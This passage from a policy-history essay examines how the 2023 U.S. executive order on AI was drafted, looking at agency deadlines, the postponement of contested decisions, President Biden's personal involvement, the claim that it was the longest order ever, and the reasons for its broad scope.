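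The draft cannot show how the departments bargained, because they had finished most of the bargaining by 23 October. An August or September version would be far more useful. Participants' later accounts don't show how the departments bargained either. Prabhakar praised the departments' cooperation, and Reed said they had not yet learned what turf to protect, but neither described an argument over a clause.

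### Whether agencies finished on time

The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. Scientific American warned that agencies might not meet the order's deadlines. Buchanan said in December 2024, "We did 100 percent of those deliverables on time."

Buchanan presumably meant every task that had fallen due, because his statement cannot have been true of the whole order. The National Science Foundation still had until April 2025 to establish four new AI research institutes, and the health department had until January 2025 to produce its strategic plan.

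Independent checks partly support him on that reading. The budget office published its guidance for agencies on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 requirements on management and staffing and reported in September 2024 that agencies had fully carried out all of them. Stanford researchers who tracked the first 90 days could not confirm every completion the White House announced, because agencies had not published enough information.

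Buchanan's own example could count as late or on time, depending on the definition. He called the national security memorandum one of the deliverables, but Biden signed it 90 days after the deadline in section 4.8. That deadline was for sending Biden a proposal, so officials could have met it without the public seeing anything. The Justice Department could likewise have sent the President the police report on time, though it published the report about five weeks after that deadline.

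The drafters had also set some tasks that were almost impossible not to finish on time. The Secretary of State had 120 days to "consider" three changes for exchange visitors and other visa holders, and could have complied by considering them and doing nothing else. A perfect record on deadlines is therefore plausible, but it is weak evidence of how much changed.

### The arguments over postponing

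Officials who put off a decision could say they did not yet know enough to make it. One expert quoted by Scientific American said the government needs to understand what is going on before it can regulate something. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, told Axios that methods for some of the order's planned standards, including red-teaming and the detection of AI-made content, did not yet exist and needed more research. A detailed rule written in October 2023 might have required companies to use a test that did not work.

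Postponing a disputed decision also kept it from holding up the rest of the order. If the Justice Department and the civil-rights groups had needed to agree on facial recognition first, agencies might have waited months for new hiring powers. Naming an official and setting a date gave the losing side more than a promise to talk later. In the meantime, the government could influence private companies through its purchases. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, predicted a "trickle-down effect", because companies that met federal requirements would often apply them to other customers too.

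The main weakness of this approach was that it left little time to act. The police report was due on 29 October 2024, a week before the presidential election, so Biden would have had less than three months to act on it if his party lost. A later president could also have revoked a final rule in the order, but agencies would first have had nearly 15 months to apply it, and people might have come to rely on it. Members of Congress saw the problem. Senator Richard Blumenthal called on Congress to write the order's standards into law, and Representative Zoe Lofgren wanted Congress to fund the science agencies adequately for the work.

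Postponing a question also meant that departments with a stake in the answer wrote the next draft. The Justice Department, whose agents and prosecutors might use these tools, wrote the report on AI in criminal justice. Its officials knew the subject well but were unlikely to recommend the strictest limits on themselves.

The case for waiting was good on copyright, where the President did not control the office doing the study, and on open weights, where the consultation produced an answer. It was weaker on federal agents' use of facial recognition. Biden could restrict this without a new law, and the evidence of wrongful arrests was already public. He had also asked officials for best practices on police technology before, in a May 2022 order on policing.

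## What the President did, and why the order was so broad and long

Biden could have settled any of the disputes among his departments, but nobody has publicly described him doing so. His aides described him as curious, and said he tried out the technology, worried about fakes and told everyone to hurry. Most of these accounts come from Reed, Zients, Prabhakar and Buchanan, who had a reason to show him as engaged because he was 80 and running for re-election. The signing is the main exception, because *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023) is an official White House transcript.

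| Episode | Date in 2023 | Source | Likely effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT demonstration in the Oval Office | Late March or early April | Diamond; Levy | Reinforced an existing priority |
| Fake images and cloned voices | Unknown | Boak and O'Brien; Washington AI Network | Higher priority for labelling AI-made content |
| Cabinet meeting | Summer | *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* | Questions about classifying models and about patents |
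| Cabinet meeting | Early October | *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* | Perhaps faster work by departments |
| "Mission: Impossible" at Camp David | Unknown, probably after 12 July | Boak and O'Brien | None visible |
| Final review | 26 October | Boak and O'Brien | Approval, with few visible changes |
| Signing | 30 October | White House | Legal force |

### The chatbot and the fakes

In the Oval Office demonstration, an aide asked ChatGPT to summarise *New Jersey v. Delaware*, a Supreme Court case about rights to the Delaware River, and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden had joked with Springsteen about the case when awarding him the National Medal of Arts. Quartz, relying on Prabhakar's interview with Wired, reported that she and Biden also had the chatbot explain the lawsuit as if to a first grader and then write a legal brief.

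Levy's March demonstration and Diamond's April one were probably the same event, since both involve this odd lawsuit. The medal ceremony was on 21 March, so the possible dates are only a couple of weeks apart.

The demonstration impressed Biden, but the work had begun before it. At the end, he told his aides that AI should be a top priority. Diamond wrote that this had been clear inside the West Wing for weeks. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, so Biden's advisers were already thinking about AI as more than a technical subject.

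Boak and O'Brien wrote that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritise labelling and watermarking. This is the most direct link any reporter has drawn between the President's own reaction and a specific part of the order. They did not name a source for the claim, but the examples around it came from an interview with Reed.

Biden partly confirmed the story. At the signing, he said he had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" Buchanan later told the Washington AI Network that Biden had also talked about the experience in the Oval Office and had described it as catalysing, though that word is Buchanan's paraphrase and does not appear in the transcript of the signing.

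Nobody has said when Biden saw the fakes. If it was in the spring, he may have encouraged his staff to get the promise on labels that the companies made in July. If it was in August, he was endorsing a promise his staff had already obtained. Either way, labelling got a prominent place in the order, appearing in both section 2(a), the principle on safety, and section 4.5. Biden also spent longer on it at the signing than on the Defense Production Act.

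Biden still could not get what he wanted from an executive order. He told the audience that "everyone has a right to know" when audio or video comes from AI, but section 4.5 created no such right. Buchanan said the government had no authority to make companies label their content. Biden also said labels would let people know that a relative's voice on the phone was real, but a scammer could avoid the label by using a tool that doesn't add one.

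### The Cabinet meetings and the film

Boak and O'Brien counted two Cabinet discussions of AI, presumably the two described in Politico's profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. At the summer meeting, Biden asked his Cabinet about classifying models and about patents, and these questions match parts of sections 4.2 and 5.2. Aides often prepare a President's questions, so these may have come from Reed's office. Even if they did, a department would have found it harder to ignore a question Biden had asked in person.

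The October meeting came too late to have widened the order much. According to a participant, Biden told the Cabinet that the rest of the world was "looking to us to lead the way". Departments were finishing their comments on the draft at the time, and his reminder may have discouraged delay.

The best-known story about Biden and the order comes from Reed, who told the Associated Press that the two had watched "Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One" at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Two days after the signing, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that the film had helped inspire him to sign.

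The dates don't support that, because the film opened on 12 July, three weeks after officials had promised executive orders. Hagy and Jones acknowledged that they didn't know when Biden saw it. Reed assumed in his remark that Biden was already worried.

The film might still have affected the text. The closest match is section 3(k), which gives models that evade human control through deception as an example of a serious risk. But Anderljung and colleagues had described that danger in nearly the same words in their July paper on frontier models, which is a much more likely source.

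### Seventy minutes in the Oval Office

On Thursday 26 October, Biden and his aides met to review and finalise the order. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, according to Boak and O'Brien, even though Biden was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and the election of a new House speaker.

If the aides' figures are right, the extra 40 minutes are good evidence that Biden was interested, but weaker evidence that he changed anything. The draft of 23 October that leaked to reporters matches the signed order in almost every passage available for comparison, and no aide has described an edit by Biden. He may have asked for changes in passages that the press did not quote.

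He also cannot have gone through the whole text in that meeting. The order has about 20,000 words, which would take 80 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, even without discussion. He and his aides probably worked from a summary or discussed selected parts, as a President normally would with a document this long.

### What Biden said when he signed

Biden signed the order in the East Room on the afternoon of 30 October, in front of about 200 people who worked on AI, by Buchanan's count. He called it the most significant action any government had ever taken on AI safety, security and trust. He also told them, "we still need Congress to act."

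Biden's description of the reporting rules went well beyond the text. He said he would "make companies prove—prove—that their most powerful systems are safe" before allowing their use, and that companies would have to share independent test results. Section 4.2 only required developers to report the results of any tests they had chosen to run, independent or not. A listener could reasonably have thought that Biden had created a licensing system.

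The transcript also provides a check on his aides' memories. After signing, Biden returned to the lectern, called the businesses and developers in the room "incredibly responsible" and thanked them "for educating us". Eight months later, Buchanan, who warned that he was giving only the gist, recalled Biden saying that civil society had a key role and that the government would need everyone's help. His version is more balanced than what Biden said, and the stories that have no transcript have probably drifted in similar ways.

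Biden's other public remarks show that he was paying attention to AI, but they don't show what he wanted in the order. At a news conference in June, he called the potential for technological change "staggering." When the seven companies made their commitments in July, he opened by joking, "I'm the AI", according to Rev's *President Biden Delivers Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Transcript* (2023).

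### Was it the longest executive order ever?

The order runs to 110 or 111 typed pages, or 36 in the smaller type of the Federal Register. Politico called it a "111-page laundry list", as quoted by Political Wire. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 150 separate requirements, while the Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 specific actions. The totals differ partly because one clause can contain several tasks.

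| Order | Subject | Length in the Federal Register |
|---|---|---|
| 13859, February 2019 | American leadership in AI | 6 pages |
| 13960, December 2020 | Trustworthy AI in government | 5 pages |
| 14110, October 2023 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | 36 pages |
| 13825, March 2018 | Rules for military trials | 465 pages, of which 462 are annexes |

Biden's order was therefore more than three times as long as Trump's two AI orders put together. The claim that no President had ever issued a longer order seems to have spread from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. Cameron Kerry, a scholar there, wrote in *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* that the order "might be the longest and most detailed in history". In *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered* (2024), he dropped the "might be" and called it the longest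 in history, at 110 pages. He did not list the orders he had compared it with. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* then repeated the claim and credited Brookings.

It is wrong as a general claim. The annexes to Trump's Order 13825, printed in the Federal Register's *2018 Amendments to the Manual for Courts-Martial, United States* (2018), rewrite much of the rulebook for trials of soldiers. Section 1 makes the first annex "a part of this order", so it is hard to treat that annex as separate from the order. President Ronald Reagan prescribed a complete courts-martial manual by executive order in 1984, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 12473* (1984).

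The page counts, which make Trump's 2018 order look thirteen times as long as Biden's, exaggerate the difference. The printers set Biden's order in ordinary Federal Register columns but reproduced the annexes to Trump's as typed sheets, one to a page. In typed pages, the 2018 order is about four times as long.

Kerry may have meant only orders that consist of instructions to agencies. If so, his claim is plausible, since the 2018 order has just three pages before the annexes. But nobody has published the comparison that would prove it.

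### Why one order covered so much

The order took the form it did mainly because the drafters had no new AI law to work with and had to build a policy from powers that Congress had given different departments for different purposes. Congress could have banned discriminatory screening software in a single statute, but Biden's staff had to write one instruction about tenant screening for the housing department, another about hiring by federal contractors for the Labor Department, and others about public benefits for the health and agriculture departments. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) likewise described the order as broad but limited by the lack of comprehensive federal legislation.

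The President's limited powers don't explain why the drafters wanted to cover so many subjects. Trump had much the same powers in 2019 and 2020, and his AI orders were short. Mark MacCarthy, another Brookings scholar, also argued that the drafters used their powers cautiously. Outside national security, he wrote, they mostly told agencies to develop voluntary standards and best practices.

The ambition came from the top of the White House. Zients told Diamond in June that the administration had to "pull every lever we have", and he later recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Buchanan attributed a very similar line to "the president and his staff, Jeff Zients and the likes", so the line may have been the team's slogan as much as an instruction from Biden.

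The two demands are in tension. Speed favours a short order on the most urgent problem, whereas using every lever takes time because more departments have to agree. The demand for speed best explains the deadlines, particularly the early ones in section 4, and the choice of a survey power that the Commerce Department already knew how to use. The demand for every lever explains why the same document covers visas, research grants, government purchasing and technical standards, but not why officials who in June had promised several orders produced one in October.

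Congress's failure to pass the privacy bill in 2022 helps to explain section 9, on privacy. Politico's profile argued that the centre of technology policy then shifted to the White House, which had limited powers but could act alone. The drafters could not give Americans a general right over their data, so they dealt with what the executive branch controlled, such as research on privacy-protecting technology and the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.

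They had not given up on legislation, though. The day after the signing, Biden met four senators from both parties who were working on AI, and Buchanan recalled the meeting as collaborative. MacCarthy thought the White House had missed an opportunity by not saying which new powers the agencies needed.

Biden and Reed both thought the government had acted too late on social media. Their regret explains the hurry and the attention to fakes, but little else in the text. At the signing, Biden blamed AI for making social media more addictive to teenagers, but he called on Congress to restrict data collection and ban advertising aimed at children, and the order itself did neither.

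Pressure from allies best explains sections 6 and 7, on workers and civil rights. Boak and O'Brien reported that labour and civil-rights groups had put significant pressure on the White House to address AI's real-world harms. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union said her group had met officials to make sure algorithmic tools "work for all of us and not just a few". The departments' own needs better explain the detailed hiring measures in section 10, though no official has confirmed that the departments asked for them.

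The gaps in the order partly support the legal explanation. Aaron Klein of Brookings noticed that the order never mentioned the banking and financial market regulators. Most of these are independent, and Klein later acknowledged that presidents commonly leave such regulators out. But the Treasury answers to the President, and the drafters assigned it only one report, on cybersecurity at financial institutions. If the White House had really used every power it had, it would have asked the Treasury for more. Perhaps the Treasury did not want more tasks, or the drafters ran out of time.

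On this evidence, the order needed so many separate clauses because there were no new powers to draw on, and it covered so many subjects because the drafters were told to use everything available. The allies and departments influenced what the drafters wrote about each subject. Politico suggested that the White House used the order's scale to hide a split over AI's present and future dangers. That is compatible with this account, because adding a section is an easy way to satisfy a group that might otherwise object.

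### What the length cost

Most of the order's instructions named an official, a task and a date, and Stanford HAI found these details much clearer than in earlier AI orders. This let outsiders check the government's work. Of the 21 requirements the White House said it had completed after 90 days, Stanford HAI (2024) could verify that 19 were finished or substantially advanced.

Some of the order's language was still vague. Hagy and Jones complained that the government would "develop tools" without saying which ones, although experts told them this was sensible because specific goals might soon be out of date. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings asked how anyone would identify a civil-rights violation inside an opaque AI system, and what an injured person could do about it. The drafters answered neither question in the order's section on civil rights.

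The order as a whole was harder to understand than its parts, and people made mistakes when they summarised it:

- The official who previewed it for reporters said agencies would finish their tasks in 90 to 365 days. The deadlines ran from 30 to 540 days.
- The Markup wrote that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would certify and test AI tools. The drafters had asked it for guidelines and standards and gave it no power to certify products.
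- Hagy and Jones wrote that the order protected people from companies training AI on their data without their knowledge. It contained no such protection.

Even the White House's own briefer got the deadlines wrong, which suggests that very few people understood all 150 requirements well. However, journalists misreport short laws too, and all three descriptions appeared within three days of the signing.

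The order's length also made important provisions easy to miss. Section 10.1 required the President's budget office to set rules for how agencies use AI. Kerry considered the resulting guidance perhaps the most consequential product of the order, but Sorelle Friedler, another Brookings contributor, described the instruction as "buried towards the end". A reader who stopped after section 4 would have read at length about a reporting rule for a handful of companies without reaching the safeguards for people who deal with federal agencies. The blogger thezvi read the whole text and concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it mostly demanded reports, almost all from within the government.

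Federal employees had to write those reports. Axios' *AI executive order hits 6-month mark* (2024) reported that they were doing the order's work on top of their existing jobs. "We didn't take things off their plate," Buchanan said. By then agencies had hired more than 150 AI specialists, about three for each of the roughly 50 federal bodies with tasks under the order.
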